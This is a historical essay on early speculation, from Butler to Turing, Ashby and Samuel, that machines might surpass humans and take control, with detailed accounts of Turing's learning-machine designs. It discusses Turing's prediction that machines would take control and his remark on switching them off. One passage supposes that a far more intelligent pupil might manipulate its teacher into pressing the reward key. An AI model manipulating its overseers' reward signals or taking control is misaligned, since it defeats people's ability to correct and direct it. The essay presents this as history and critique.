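# Early speculation on machines surpassing and succeeding human intelligence, 1945 to the 1960s

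## Computers and the question of machine thought after 1945

Between 1945 and the late 1960s, several founders of computing and its neighbouring sciences argued in print that machines might one day think better than human beings. Some concluded that such machines would take control of human affairs or replace humanity. The first of them wrote when only a handful of electronic computers existed, and even in 1951 the fast memory of a new machine might hold no more than about 500 instructions. They based their arguments on these new machines, but part of the reasoning was much older.

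### The stored-program computer

In 1945 the word "computer" still usually meant a person who calculated for a living, using pencil, paper and a book of rules. A stored-program computer replaces the paper and the book of rules with a single memory that holds both the numbers and the instructions for handling them. An operator can give it a new job by loading new instructions, without rewiring the machine. The first such program ran at the University of Manchester on 21 June 1948, according to ETHW's *Manchester University "Baby" Computer and its Derivatives, 1948-1951*. The "Baby" was a test rig with a main store of 32 words, and it took 1.2 milliseconds to carry out each instruction (Lavington, 1975, *A History of Manchester Computers*).

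A full-sized descendant, the Ferranti Mark 1, reached the university in February 1951. One of its designers, Kilburn (1951), gave its specifications in *The New Universal Digital Computing Machine at the University of Manchester*. The fast electronic store held 10,240 binary digits (about 1.3 kilobytes), enough for 512 instructions and nothing else. A magnetic drum held a further 150,000 digits. An addition took 1.2 milliseconds and a multiplication 2.16. According to a 1951 article reproduced in The Engineer's *The world's first general purpose computer*, the machine did 600 multiplications of ten-digit numbers in two seconds, a normal day's work for a "girl with a standard desk calculation machine". The article also gave its memory as 16,000 twelve-digit numbers, which is about four times what Kilburn reported and roughly what the drum would have held with every track in use.

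Most of the work that Kilburn listed for the machine in *Nature* in 1951 was ordinary applied mathematics: differential equations from biology, matrix calculations for the cotton and aircraft industries, and lens design. Chess problems came last. He also suggested, with only a calculation in mind, that a computer should help to specify the best possible computer. Designers had to trade speed against size and reliability largely by personal experience and intuition, and a computer supplied with data on its components might settle the trade-offs better.

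Two features of the new machines moved the question of machine thought out of philosophy and towards engineering. The first was universality. The British mathematician Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that a single machine, given suitable instructions, could imitate any other machine of a very broad class. So if a machine could think at all, people would need to find the right program and enough storage and speed to run it, but they would not need to invent a special apparatus. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) prints a letter of about June 1951 in which Turing called the gap between brain and machine "largely a quantitative matter". He also allowed that the necessary storage might be more than anyone would ever have, and that even with it people might never find the program.

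The other feature was that a program could alter itself. Instructions were stored as rows of digits, so the machine could do arithmetic on them as on any other number. To add up a hundred numbers stored in consecutive places, a programmer could write a hundred instructions, one for each place, or write a single instruction, "add the number in place 1", and repeat it with another that raised the place number by one each time. This was everyday practice, and the Manchester engineers built a special unit to make it easier. In principle, a program could also replace whole stretches of its own instructions, with the replacements depending on how well the earlier ones had worked.

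As early as February 1947, Turing told the London Mathematical Society that a machine that learned from experience might end with its instructions "altered beyond recognition" (quoted in FutureLearn's *Alan Turing and imitation*), much as a pupil improves on what a teacher has taught. A program can also learn while its instructions stay fixed, by changing the numbers they use, as the checkers-playing programs of the 1950s did. In either case, the machine could come to do things its programmer had never written down.

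### The main writers

Six people wrote most of the important work on this subject, and nearly all of them knew one another. Turing (1912–1954) had worked with the mathematician John von Neumann at Princeton before the war. He spent the war breaking ciphers at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre. He then designed the ACE computer for the National Physical Laboratory and moved to Manchester in 1948. I. J. Good (1916–2009) came to Bletchley straight from a Cambridge doctorate in mathematics. He was the main statistician there under Turing and the mathematician Max Newman, according to Husbands and Holland's *The Ratio Club*. He continued working for British intelligence after the war and later became a professor of statistics in Virginia.

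W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972) was a psychiatrist who ran research at a hospital in Gloucester and wanted to explain adaptive behaviour in mechanical terms. In a November 1946 letter, reproduced on ashby.info, Turing advised him to run his experiments on the ACE "instead of building a special machine". Ashby nevertheless built the homeostat, a 1948 electromechanical device that adapted to disturbances.

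In the United States, von Neumann (1903–1957) outlined the stored-program design in his 1945 report on a planned computer, the EDVAC. Turing referred to the report in his own proposal for the ACE. According to *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, Turing's proposal went much further into circuits, sample programs and cost. Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the name "cybernetics" to the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and his 1948 book of that title made the subject fashionable. In 1943 the brain scientist Warren McCulloch (1898–1969) and the logician Walter Pitts had published a paper that treated nerve cells as elements of a logical calculus, which made it natural to compare brains with computers.

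Two series of meetings kept this circle in contact. The Macy conferences in the United States began in March 1946, with McCulloch in the chair and Wiener and von Neumann prominent. Turing was invited but could not attend, according to Cosmos. The Ratio Club, a London dining club whose members included Turing, Good and Ashby, barred professors so that members could speculate freely. McCulloch gave its first talk, in September 1949, and Turing later spoke there on "Educating a Digital Computer". In 1952 Ashby took the homeostat to a Macy conference at McCulloch's invitation, according to the University of Illinois Archives. When two people in this circle reach the same conclusion in their writing, one may have got it from the other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

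### The view they wrote against

Most educated people in the 1940s thought the question of whether machines could think was confused. One dictionary definition of the time described a machine as moving mechanically, "as contrasted with a being having life, consciousness and will", which made a thinking machine a contradiction in terms. Gonçalves reports that a participant in a 1949 Manchester seminar on mind and machine quoted this definition against Turing.

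At the end of October 1946 Lord Mountbatten gave a speech on the coming "electronic brain". He predicted chess-playing machines, desk-sized memory machines in place of reference libraries and a "revolution of the mind", according to The Press's report *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946). Within days Douglas Hartree, a physicist and one of Britain's leading experts on calculating machines, wrote to *The Times* to object to the name, saying the machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do". In a 1949 book he also cited Ada Lovelace, who had written in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to perform. The quarrel was also political. *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, by Gonçalves, describes disputes in which Turing's side asked for "fair play" for machines, while the other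 side associated such talk with a fashion for decrying human reason that "leads straight to Nazism".

Wiener later gave the fullest statement of what people took the view to imply. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) attributes to "the man in the street" the belief that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. Wiener said people inferred from this that a machine must stay subject to its makers, who could step in at any time and change its course, and so they dismissed warnings about machines. His attribution was a little unfair, since Hartree, an expert, held the view too. But he was right that the view contains two claims, that a machine adds nothing of its own and that it therefore cannot escape its owner's control. A person could accept the first and still doubt the second, because someone who knows every instruction in a program may not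 foresee what it will do in time to intervene. Turing and Wiener attacked both claims, chiefly by pointing to machines that learn.

### Samuel Butler's argument

The warnings that people dismissed came from Samuel Butler (1835–1902), a young Englishman who was living in New Zealand when he read Darwin's *Origin of Species*. On 13 June 1863 the Christchurch *Press* printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". The same newspaper reported Mountbatten's speech in 1946.

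Butler first argued that machinery, from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern*, had developed much faster than animals and plants. He then proposed that machines were a new kingdom of life, shaped by their usefulness to people as organisms are shaped by natural selection. Useful types multiply and improve, useless ones die out, and some machines keep parts that no longer do anything, as animals keep rudimentary organs. He added that people were giving machines more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would in time be to machines what intellect had been to humanity.

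Butler next observed that people serve machines by feeding them, repairing them and building new ones, and that more people spend their lives doing so each year. He took some comfort from the fact that machines could not yet reproduce alone and so depended on people. The machines would therefore have reason to treat their keepers well, and humanity would live under them as horses and dogs live under humanity, "probably better off" than in its present wild state but still "the inferior race". He then abruptly concluded that people should destroy every machine at once. If anyone replied that this was impossible, he argued, that proved the servitude had already begun.

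Butler had just predicted that machines would treat people kindly, so his case for destroying them rests on the unstated premise that losing first place is intolerable even without suffering. The evolutionary analogy is also weak, because machines do not breed and compete by themselves; people decide which to build, and could decide otherwise. Butler answered this objection in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where he expanded the letter into "The Book of the Machines". As Taylor and Dorin explain in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, he argued there that machines already reproduce collectively, since other machines make nearly all of them, and that needing human help does not disqualify them, since flowers need bees. He also argued that people's decisions about machines are not really free. Each owner profits from a better machine, so machines have "preyed upon man's grovelling preference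 for his material over his spiritual interests". The people of Erewhon accept the argument and destroy their machines.

It is unclear how much of this Butler believed. In 1865 he published a second newspaper piece that treated machines as extensions of the human body and as good for the species. When reviewers took the machine chapters of *Erewhon* for a joke at Darwin's expense, he denied it. In the preface to the second edition, he described the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a book he declined to name.

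Fiction writers drew such conclusions more freely. Taylor and Dorin show that by the 1930s magazine stories had machines designing their own offspring, and John W. Campbell's "The Machine" (1935) centered on a thinking machine with orders to make better versions of itself. These ideas therefore predated the computer, but after 1945 they gained advocates who built computers or knew people who did. Critics of the ideas were the first to bring Butler back into the discussion. Gonçalves found that in June 1949 a Catholic priest, in a letter to *The Times*, and then an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* invoked Butler's *Erewhon* and urged scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's research. Turing referred to Butler himself in 1950 and 1951. Wiener, in a passage that appears in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, wrote that automatic factories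 had made Butler's "metaphorical dominance of the machines" a practical problem.

### Surpassing and succession

People often use one name for two different predictions. *Surpassing* means that machines do better than people at intellectual work, whoever remains in charge. *Succession* means that machines replace humanity as the leading intelligence, even if people survive, as Butler's domesticated humans do.

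Machines can surpass people to different degrees. The Ferranti machine surpassed everyone in Manchester at multiplication but at nothing else of note, and in 1960 Wiener distinguished machines that exceed people in performing a task from machines that exceed them in intelligence. Even complete surpassing would not amount to succession. A computer could outdo every living mathematician and still belong to a university that runs it when somebody books time and switches it off at night. To predict succession as well, a writer has to assume that people could not keep control of something abler than themselves, would not bother to, or perhaps should not.

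Butler explained succession differently. In his account, people lose their position by becoming dependent on machines, one profitable improvement at a time, and the machines need no ideas of their own. His argument therefore loses very little if nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody put in, though Wiener's contemporaries insisted on this point and thought it refuted him.

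## Turing's argument from teachable machines to machines in control

Like Butler, Turing argued that machines would end up in charge, but he thought this would happen because they would learn to become more intelligent than people, not because people would come to depend on them, as Butler had argued. He developed the argument over about four years, in a 1947 lecture, a 1948 report, a 1950 paper and two talks from around 1951. His account of learning grew more detailed over that time, but his account of how machines would take control never exceeded a few sentences.

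### Masters, servants and pupils

On 20 February 1947 Turing lectured to the London Mathematical Society about the ACE, the computer he was designing. According to the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*, this was the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence. Turing divided the people who would work with the machine into "masters", who would write its programs, and "servants", who would feed it punched cards and otherwise tend it. He expected the machine to take over the work of both. Automatic devices could replace the "girls" who read values off graphs and punched them on cards. The masters would be replaced too, because once any part of their work became routine, somebody could write a program to do it. Turing suspected that they would resist by surrounding their work with mystery and making excuses in "well chosen gibberish".

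This argument covers only work that people have already reduced to a routine, and it does not require a learning machine. For all other work, Turing relied on programs that changed their own instructions with experience. A machine running such a program would need contact with human beings so that "it may adapt itself to their standards" (quoted by FutureLearn). He thought chess might be a good place to start because the opponent's moves would automatically provide this contact.

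In 1948, while on leave from the National Physical Laboratory, Turing wrote it a report called "Intelligent Machinery", which was still unpublished when he died. He compared the cortex of a newborn child to an "unorganised machine", a network of simple units with more or less random connections, and argued that training could organise either. He tried this on paper with a machine whose table of instructions was mostly blank. Whenever the machine reached a situation that the table did not cover, it picked an action at random and entered it provisionally. A pain signal cancelled all the provisional entries, and a pleasure signal made them permanent. Turing trained such a machine into a universal one, able to imitate any other, but he found the method a little disappointing because it did not much resemble the way anyone teaches a child.

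Turing also considered what sort of body the pupil should have. An engineer could replace a man part by part with cameras, microphones, wheels and motors, and let the resulting machine roam the countryside to find things out for itself. Turing thought this would be slow and impractical, and joked that it would seriously endanger ordinary citizens. He preferred a machine with almost no body, which could learn games, languages, codebreaking and mathematics.

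### The child machine

Turing's main practical reason for teaching a machine was to save labour. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people who discarded nothing would need about fifty years to fill the store (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is roughly 1.1 billion), so he wanted a faster method.

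Turing proposed a child machine, a fairly simple program that teachers would educate to adult ability. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If it instead starts out with a great deal of mechanism, programmers have to write all of that by hand, and teaching the machine saves them little work.

Turing expected to need several attempts, so he planned to try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution. The structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement corresponds to natural selection. Turing hoped that the process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can see why a machine is failing can choose the next change deliberately instead of relying on random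 mutations.

Turing proposed to teach the machine partly through reward and punishment signals. A punishment signal would make the events just before it less likely to happen again, and a reward signal would make the events that led to it more likely. These signals could only be part of the method because each one conveys very little information. Turing noted that a boy who had to guess the text of the poem "Casabianca", with a blow for every wrong guess, would be very sore by the end. The machine would therefore also need a language in which its teacher could give it facts and orders. Turing reported that he had taught one child machine a few things, but by a method too unorthodox to count as a real success.

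### The learning machine of the "heretical theory"

Turing described a learning machine more fully in a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. The Turing Archive's catalogue entry for the typescripts (*AMT/B/4*) dates the talk to about 1951 and lists its audience as the '51 Society at Manchester, a BBC radio programme in which a panel discussed a guest's talk. The panel's regulars included Max Newman, by then professor of mathematics at Manchester, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. In the talk, Turing disputed the common claim that "You cannot make a machine to think for you."

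Turing worried that an engineer could cheat by arranging a machine's lessons to build up exactly the structure he had planned all along, which Turing thought was almost as bad as hiding a man inside. He therefore proposed giving the teaching and the engineering to different people. A schoolmaster with no detailed knowledge of the machine's inner workings would teach it through a typewriter keyboard. A mechanic would keep it running and, if he suspected a fault, could return it to an earlier state and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons from there, but he could not do any teaching. These rules served only to show that the mechanic was honest, and Turing did not expect anyone to follow them in early experiments.

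Turing's machine would keep a chronological record of every remark it made or received, every move in its games and every card it played. Such a list is hard to use by itself, so the machine would also have "indexes of experiences". One might list words alphabetically with the times at which each had come up, as a book's index lists pages. Another might list patterns of stones that had appeared on parts of a Go board. Later in its education, the machine could start recording parts of its own internal state, which Turing described as remembering its thoughts. It could also add new kinds of index after finding regularities in the old ones.

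To make a choice, the machine would look up features of its present situation, find what it had done in similar situations and check whether the results had been good or bad. These precedents would often conflict. For example, if the indexes turned up nine similar positions on the Go board, five might favour a move in the corner and four a move in the centre. Turing's starting rule was to count the votes, so the machine would play in the corner. He admitted this was crude but pointed out that engineers often solve problems with crude rules of thumb. An advanced machine might study its own voting rule in the same way and replace it with a better one.

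The machine also needed a way to tell good results from bad ones. Turing gave the schoolmaster two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. In time the machine would learn to seek things regularly associated with the pleasure key and avoid those associated with the pain key. It might find certain signs of the schoolmaster's anger so ominous that he no longer had to "apply the cane".

Finally, each machine would have a tape with a random series of 0s and 1s on it, and would use these digits in making its choices. Two machines with the same schooling could then turn out differently. The tape also let an experimenter steer a machine by faking some of the digits, and Turing gave an example with ten faked choices. Suppose that at ten particular points the tape decides between two options, and that the experimenter fixes the digit each time to get the option he wants. An honest tape has a one-in-two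 chance of producing the wanted digit at each point, so its chance of producing all ten is

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

If 1,024 machines had the same education and unaltered random tapes, on average one would make the same ten choices by chance, so Turing concluded that about one machine in 1,024 would develop as far as the one with the faked tape. Fixing ten digits therefore has about the same effect as raising a thousand machines and keeping the best, provided the experimenter knows which choices to fix. With twenty faked choices, only about one machine in a million would match the faked one.

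Turing warned that nobody could make this calculation exact, since "degree of development" is subjective and the faked machine might also have been lucky in its other choices. The figure could be wrong in the other direction too, because a different set of ten choices might have worked just as well. Still, the calculation gives a rough measure of the experimenter's contribution, which helps with the worry about cheating. Ten binary digits of help is very little compared with everything else the machine would have to learn.

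The design leaves some hard problems open. Any two situations are similar in some respects and different in others, so the machine has to learn which similarities matter before its votes are useful. It also has to identify which of its choices led to a result. If it loses a long game of Go and the schoolmaster presses the pain key, the bad move may have come a hundred moves earlier. Turing's 1950 rule, which discourages the events just before a punishment, would then discourage the wrong ones.

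### From learning to control

After describing the machine, Turing asked his listeners to assume "for the sake of argument" that it was possible. He expected great opposition to building it, both on religious grounds and from intellectuals who feared for their jobs. He thought the intellectuals were probably mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. Once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could talk to each other "to sharpen their wits". He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

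This short passage is the talk's whole case that machines would both surpass and succeed humans. It assumes that a machine could learn from experience, which Turing had argued for with some care, although he had only a sketch of a design and a few experiments. He did much less to show that a learning machine would overtake its teachers. A machine trained with a schoolmaster's keys learns to do what the schoolmaster approves of, and it might stop improving at about the point where he can no longer tell good work from better. This is less of a problem in chess and Go, where the rules determine who has won, but much intellectual work has no such rules.

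The two reasons Turing gave have some force. When a person dies, most of what they have learned is lost, and the next person has to start again. Turing had written in 1948 that a human education could take twenty years or more. A machine that kept its memory and indexes would not have this problem. But a long life helps only if the machine goes on learning. People also sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so Turing needed a reason to think machines would gain more from talking than people do.

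Turing's own design suggests an argument that he did not use. The mechanic can return the machine to an earlier state, so somebody must have a record of that state. The same record could be loaded into other machines, so one education could serve any number of them. Each could then learn something different and tell the others.

Turing also gave no real support for his claim that machines "would not take long" to overtake people. In the 1950 paper he had compared minds to atomic piles. He suggested that most minds produce less than one new idea for each idea they receive, but that a few produce many more, and he asked whether a machine could do what those few do. This would help explain a rapid growth of ideas, but he did not connect it with machines overtaking people. He also did not suggest that machines would design better machines, the central step in Good's later argument.

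The move from greater intelligence to control is the weakest part. With his "therefore", Turing assumes that control follows from ability, but able people often work for less able ones who own the building or pay the wages. He needed a further premise, perhaps that the machines would want control, or that people would hand it to them. His reference to *Erewhon* could supply the second premise but not the first, because Butler's machines do not win by being clever. In his 1947 lecture, Turing had already described the computer taking over the work of its programmers, whom he called masters, one routine at a time. If this happened in every office, machines might eventually make most of a society's decisions. However, Turing did not connect these ideas. In the lecture he was discussing programmers rather than rulers, and the danger that worried him was that they would keep the machines out.

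He also did not say what would happen to the pleasure and pain keys once the pupil became much more intelligent than the schoolmaster. The keys give the schoolmaster a good deal of power over his pupil while he is the more intelligent of the two. A much more intelligent pupil might still respond to them, or might learn to get the schoolmaster to press the pleasure key.

### The BBC talk of May 1951

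Turing gave the other talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951. It was the third of five talks by British computer pioneers, each lasting about twenty minutes. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, reports that a typical broadcast on this highbrow service had about 90,000 listeners in 1949. No recording survives, but a BBC transcript and Turing's annotated script do.

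Most of the talk is about whether a computer could behave like a brain. Turing again relied on the universality of computers, and he granted that the argument works only if a brain is a kind of machine whose behaviour calculation could in principle predict. He thought a computer would probably need at least a hundred times the storage of the Manchester machine to imitate a brain. Writing the program was a harder problem, which he compared to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island, short of paper and not knowing what to put on it anyway. He agreed that nobody yet knew how to program a computer to behave like a brain, and would say only that the process should be closely related to teaching.

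Turing then turned to what he called the irrational arguments. He said many people opposed the idea of a thinking machine simply because they did not like it, and he could see why. A machine that could think might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept control of such machines, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would still "as a species, feel greatly humbled". He added that pigs or rats might also overtake humanity one day, but nobody worried about this because people had lived with both animals for so long without their becoming much more intelligent. He called the danger from machines remote but much closer than this, and "certainly something which can give us anxiety".

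Turing was more cautious on the Third Programme than in his talk on the heretical theory, in which the machines take control. He suggested that people might try to prevent this by switching the machines off, but left open whether they could. He then argued that surpassing would be humiliating even without succession, because the humiliation comes from being less intelligent than something else, whoever is in charge.

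Turing was probably too quick to attribute the opposition to dislike. Jones found one review of the talk, by Martin Armstrong in *The Listener*. Armstrong wrote that every few minutes he had wanted to raise his hand and ask what Turing meant. He admitted that he disliked the idea of a thinking machine, but said that it did not frighten him and that he objected because it seemed to rest on a misuse of words.

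### How seriously Turing meant it

Readers have long disagreed about these passages, partly because Turing was a funny writer. Denis Williams, who knew him at Cambridge, said that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". In an introduction to Turing's 1950 paper, Jack Copeland quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who described the paper as "propaganda" and remembered Turing reading parts of it aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle. Copeland called the 1951 predictions "comic-strip stuff" in 2004. An article published by Oxford University Press (2018) takes them as satire of both dystopian and utopian views of machine intelligence. On this reading, the machines that never die and sharpen each other's wits are a joke about people who fear an imminent superhuman machine, and Turing's 1949 remark that another machine would best appreciate a machine's sonnet satirizes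 the utopian view.

Gonçalves argued in 2023 that this reading makes the jokes too harmless. He also called the passages satire, but he meant irony with a serious point. Turing had made much the same argument every year from 1947 to 1951, so it was hardly a passing joke. The first objection he listed in the 1948 report was people's unwillingness to admit that humanity could have intellectual rivals, and he added that intellectual people "have more to lose". He repeated the point in the 1950 paper, in his reply to what he called the "heads in the sand" objection. Gonçalves concluded that Turing was aiming at intellectuals in powerful positions, like the masters of 1947, more than at humanity in general. In his view, Turing expected machines to overtake such people and looked forward to it, because he hoped that machines with individual owners and teachers would spread power more evenly.

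The first part of this reading is convincing, but the part about spreading power has less support. Gonçalves based the idea of individual owners on Newman's memory of a joke in which Turing imagined proud owners repeating the funny things their machines had said that morning, as parents do with small children. It is also hard to see how machines that had taken control would leave power more evenly spread among people. In the BBC talk, the whole species feels humbled, and Turing compares its position with that of pigs and rats, which suggests that he had more than one profession in mind.

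On a plainer reading, Turing was making a forecast. He hedged these statements as a forecaster would, with phrases such as "it seems probable" and "if it comes at all", which would be odd in a pure joke. He gave the BBC audience a rough date and refused to offer what he called the customary "grain of comfort", a promise that machines would never match some particular human trait. People at the BBC seem to have taken him to mean what he said. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, a BBC staff member named Holme thought that in the 1950 paper Turing did "no more than declare his faith" in what people could soon achieve, a criticism of his evidence that assumes he was sincere.

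Gonçalves's reading and the plainer one are compatible, since a satire on people who think they can never have rivals works best if the rivals are really coming. Most of Turing's jokes are also about people, especially nervous intellectuals, and his claims about what machines could do are mostly straightforward. He very probably believed that machines would surpass people. It is harder to know what he thought about control, because he took the idea from a satirical novel, gave it one sentence, and allowed in the BBC talk that people might be able to switch the machines off.

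Turing ended his BBC talk by saying that thinking was still rather mysterious, and that trying to build a thinking machine would help people find out how they think. He did not suggest that anyone should stop trying to build one.

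## Whether a machine can do more than its designer put in

Turing expected machines to surpass the people who built and taught them. Many of his contemporaries thought this impossible in principle, since a machine only carries out a design that a person supplied. They quoted Ada Lovelace as their authority.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

In *Notes by the Translator* (1843), Lovelace commented at length on a French memoir she had translated about Babbage's Analytical Engine. In the note reproduced in *Ada Lovelace* (2012), she warned readers against "exaggerated ideas" of the engine's powers. She wrote that it could "follow analysis" but had "no power of anticipating" mathematical truths. She was describing a single machine, which nobody had built.

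Turing took Lovelace's remark from Hartree's 1949 book, where Hartree was more open-minded than his letter to *The Times* suggests. Hartree wrote that electronic equipment might one day "think for itself", or learn through something like a conditioned reflex, and called the question "stimulating and exciting". Turing (1950) agreed with him, noting that Lovelace's lack of evidence that a machine could think for itself was not evidence that none could. Turing also pointed out that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so if any digital machine can think for itself, the engine could have imitated it, given enough storage and speed and the right program.

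Some people put the objection differently, saying that a machine can never do anything "really new". Turing asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work had not simply come from what they were taught. He preferred to answer the claim that a machine can never "take us by surprise", because machines frequently surprised him. He gave the example of assuming in a hurry that two voltages were equal, forgetting the assumption, and then being surprised by the experiment. This example does not help him much, because any object can surprise someone who has made a wrong assumption about it.

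Turing thought the belief that machines cannot surprise us came from a mistake that philosophers and mathematicians often make, which is to assume that a mind that knows a fact also knows all its consequences. If that were true, a programmer who understood a program would already know its results. But a child can learn the rules of checkers in a few minutes, and in 1950 nobody knew how a perfect game would end, even though the rules determine the result. A machine can therefore follow its instructions exactly and still produce something its programmer did not know.

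This reply applies to every kind of calculation, including a desk calculator's sums, so it does not show that a machine could find a better method than the one its designer gave it. Turing relied on learning for that. He expected machines to help write their own programs and to modify them after observing the results of their behaviour, which he called "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams".

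### Ashby on variation and selection

A chess program seemed a natural test case. A February 1950 article in Scientific American, since republished as *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning*, accepted that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer". In his 1952 paper "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?", Ashby asked how that could happen. He connected the question with the argument from design, an old argument for the existence of God, which assumes that nothing can show more design than its maker put into it.

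Ashby's solution was to give the machine a source of random variation and a means of selection. The machine tries out ways of playing that nobody chose for it, keeps those that lead to wins and drops those that lead to losses. The designer supplies the random source and the test, but not the moves. The editor who reprinted the paper beside Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956) summed up its conclusion by saying that the machine's true designer is the combination of its builder and the environment that sends it information. Ashby could grant that nothing comes out of a machine unless something goes in, because on this view the designer is not the only source of input. Every opponent who beats the machine also puts something into it.

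In the 1956 paper he wanted to apply the same principle to society's problems. He wrote that people had built "a civilization beyond our understanding", and that looking for a genius to manage it was no use, because intelligence tests had found nobody with an IQ above 200. He compared this search to Romans trying to breed stronger slaves when they needed a steam engine. A modern workman controls a thousand horsepower, though his muscles supply about a tenth of one. An "intelligence-amplifier" with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million, though that figure has no clear meaning, since IQ scores compare people with one another. Time's *Intelligence Amplifier* presented the idea to a wide public, using a bulldozer as the comparison instead of a steam engine.

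Ashby could propose such a machine because he thought that solving a problem means selecting an answer, and that producing answers is easy. He calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, if their left and right turns are read as a code, spell out a given 13-symbol equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. A child who doodles may write a true equation, but will write false ones just as readily. With some mathematical experience, the child becomes "not more but less productive", because he has learned to reject the false ones.

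A critic would reply that the machine can select only what its designer made it select. Ashby compared this critic to a medieval engineer who knew that no lever gives out more work than a man puts in, and concluded that no machine could amplify a man's power. A stoker disproves this by shovelling coal, because his small effort releases the much larger energy of the fuel. Selection can also work in two stages, as when a gardener picks a sieve that then picks out the stones for him.

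Ashby measured the gain in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. A man who knows two plumbers and decides to call Green makes a one-bit selection. His secretary then picks Green's number out of a directory of 50,000, a selection of 15.6 bits. The example refutes the critic, but it also shows that the measure has little to do with intelligence, since looking up a number takes less thought than choosing a plumber. Amplified selection is impressive only if the selector can find good answers that nobody has already listed.

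Ashby's machine would do more than its designer put in by making random changes until it met conditions the designer had set. The homeostat worked this way. It had about 300,000 possible combinations of settings, taken from a table of random numbers, and it kept trying them until its four needles were stable at the centre. Ashby had not worked out in advance which combination would restore stability after which disturbance.

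### Searching twenty switches

Random search may take far too long, and Ashby spent the second half of his paper on this objection. Suppose that a machine has 20 two-way switches and that only one joint setting is right. The number of settings is

2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

If a single lamp lights only when all 20 switches are right, a setting with 19 correct switches looks the same as one with none. The machine has to try the settings one at a time, which at one a second could take twelve days. If each switch has its own lamp, the machine can test each switch in both positions and needs at most 40 trials, which take less than a minute.

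Dividing the problem only partly still reduces the number of trials. With four lamps, each for a group of five switches, the machine needs at most 4 × 2⁵ = 128 trials. With two groups of ten, it needs at most 2,048.

If a problem has *n* parts with *k* possibilities each, a joint search covers *kⁿ* cases and a separate search covers *kn*. Ashby took a thousand parts with a hundred possibilities each. At one case a second, a joint search would last about 10¹⁹⁹³ years, and a device that tested a million cases every microsecond would reduce this only to 10¹⁹⁸¹ years. A separate search would take 100,000 trials, or a little over a day at one a second. Faster machines are therefore almost no help when the parts cannot be searched separately.

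Ashby made such a count for chess and got it wrong. He assumed ten men on each side with six possible moves each, multiplied the possibilities for all ten men at every turn, and concluded that a machine examining a million cases a second would need nearly a billion billion years to look two moves ahead for each side. But a player moves only one man at a time, so there are about 60 moves at each turn and 60⁴, or about 13 million, lines of play. The same machine could examine them all in about 13 seconds.

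Separate search works only if the machine can recognise partial success, and in social problems it often cannot. Ashby's example was a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. These conditions affect one another, so a policy that improves one may worsen another. Ashby believed that social systems divide into fairly independent parts often enough for the method to work, but he admitted that nobody had explored this adequately. He also listed other ways to shorten a search. In aircraft design, for example, a small change usually makes a small difference, so a designer can move towards the best value without testing every one. He thought chess was a misleading test for a mechanical brain because a small change there, such as moving a rook by one square, can change everything.

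Somebody must also decide what counts as success, because Ashby's amplifier only helps a person find a solution that meets the chosen criteria. In the example, Ashby chose the three conditions himself, and the machine would stop at any arrangement that satisfied them, including one he would have rejected for a reason he had forgotten to list.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, who spent his spare time at IBM teaching a computer to play checkers, provided better evidence than Ashby's theorem and homeostat. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a program could learn in "8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time" to play better than the person who wrote it.

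A complete search of checkers would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices, so the program looked only a few moves ahead. It normally examined three moves, counting each side's separately, and went as far as 20 when captures were pending. It scored the positions it reached and worked backwards on the assumption that the opponent would always make the reply that was worst for the machine. The score was a weighted sum,

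score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … ,

in which each *f* measured some feature of the board and each *w* gave the importance of that feature. Samuel tried two methods of learning.

In rote learning, the program stored the positions it met and the scores it calculated for them. If a three-move search ended at a stored position whose score was already based on three further moves, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. It discarded positions it seldom used. It also lowered a score slightly for each move between the position and the result, because otherwise quick and slow wins scored the same and the program made aimless moves in won positions. With about 53,000 positions stored, it played very good openings and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game had barely improved. Samuel rated it "a rather better-than-average novice" and estimated that a much better middle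 game would take at least 20 times as many positions.

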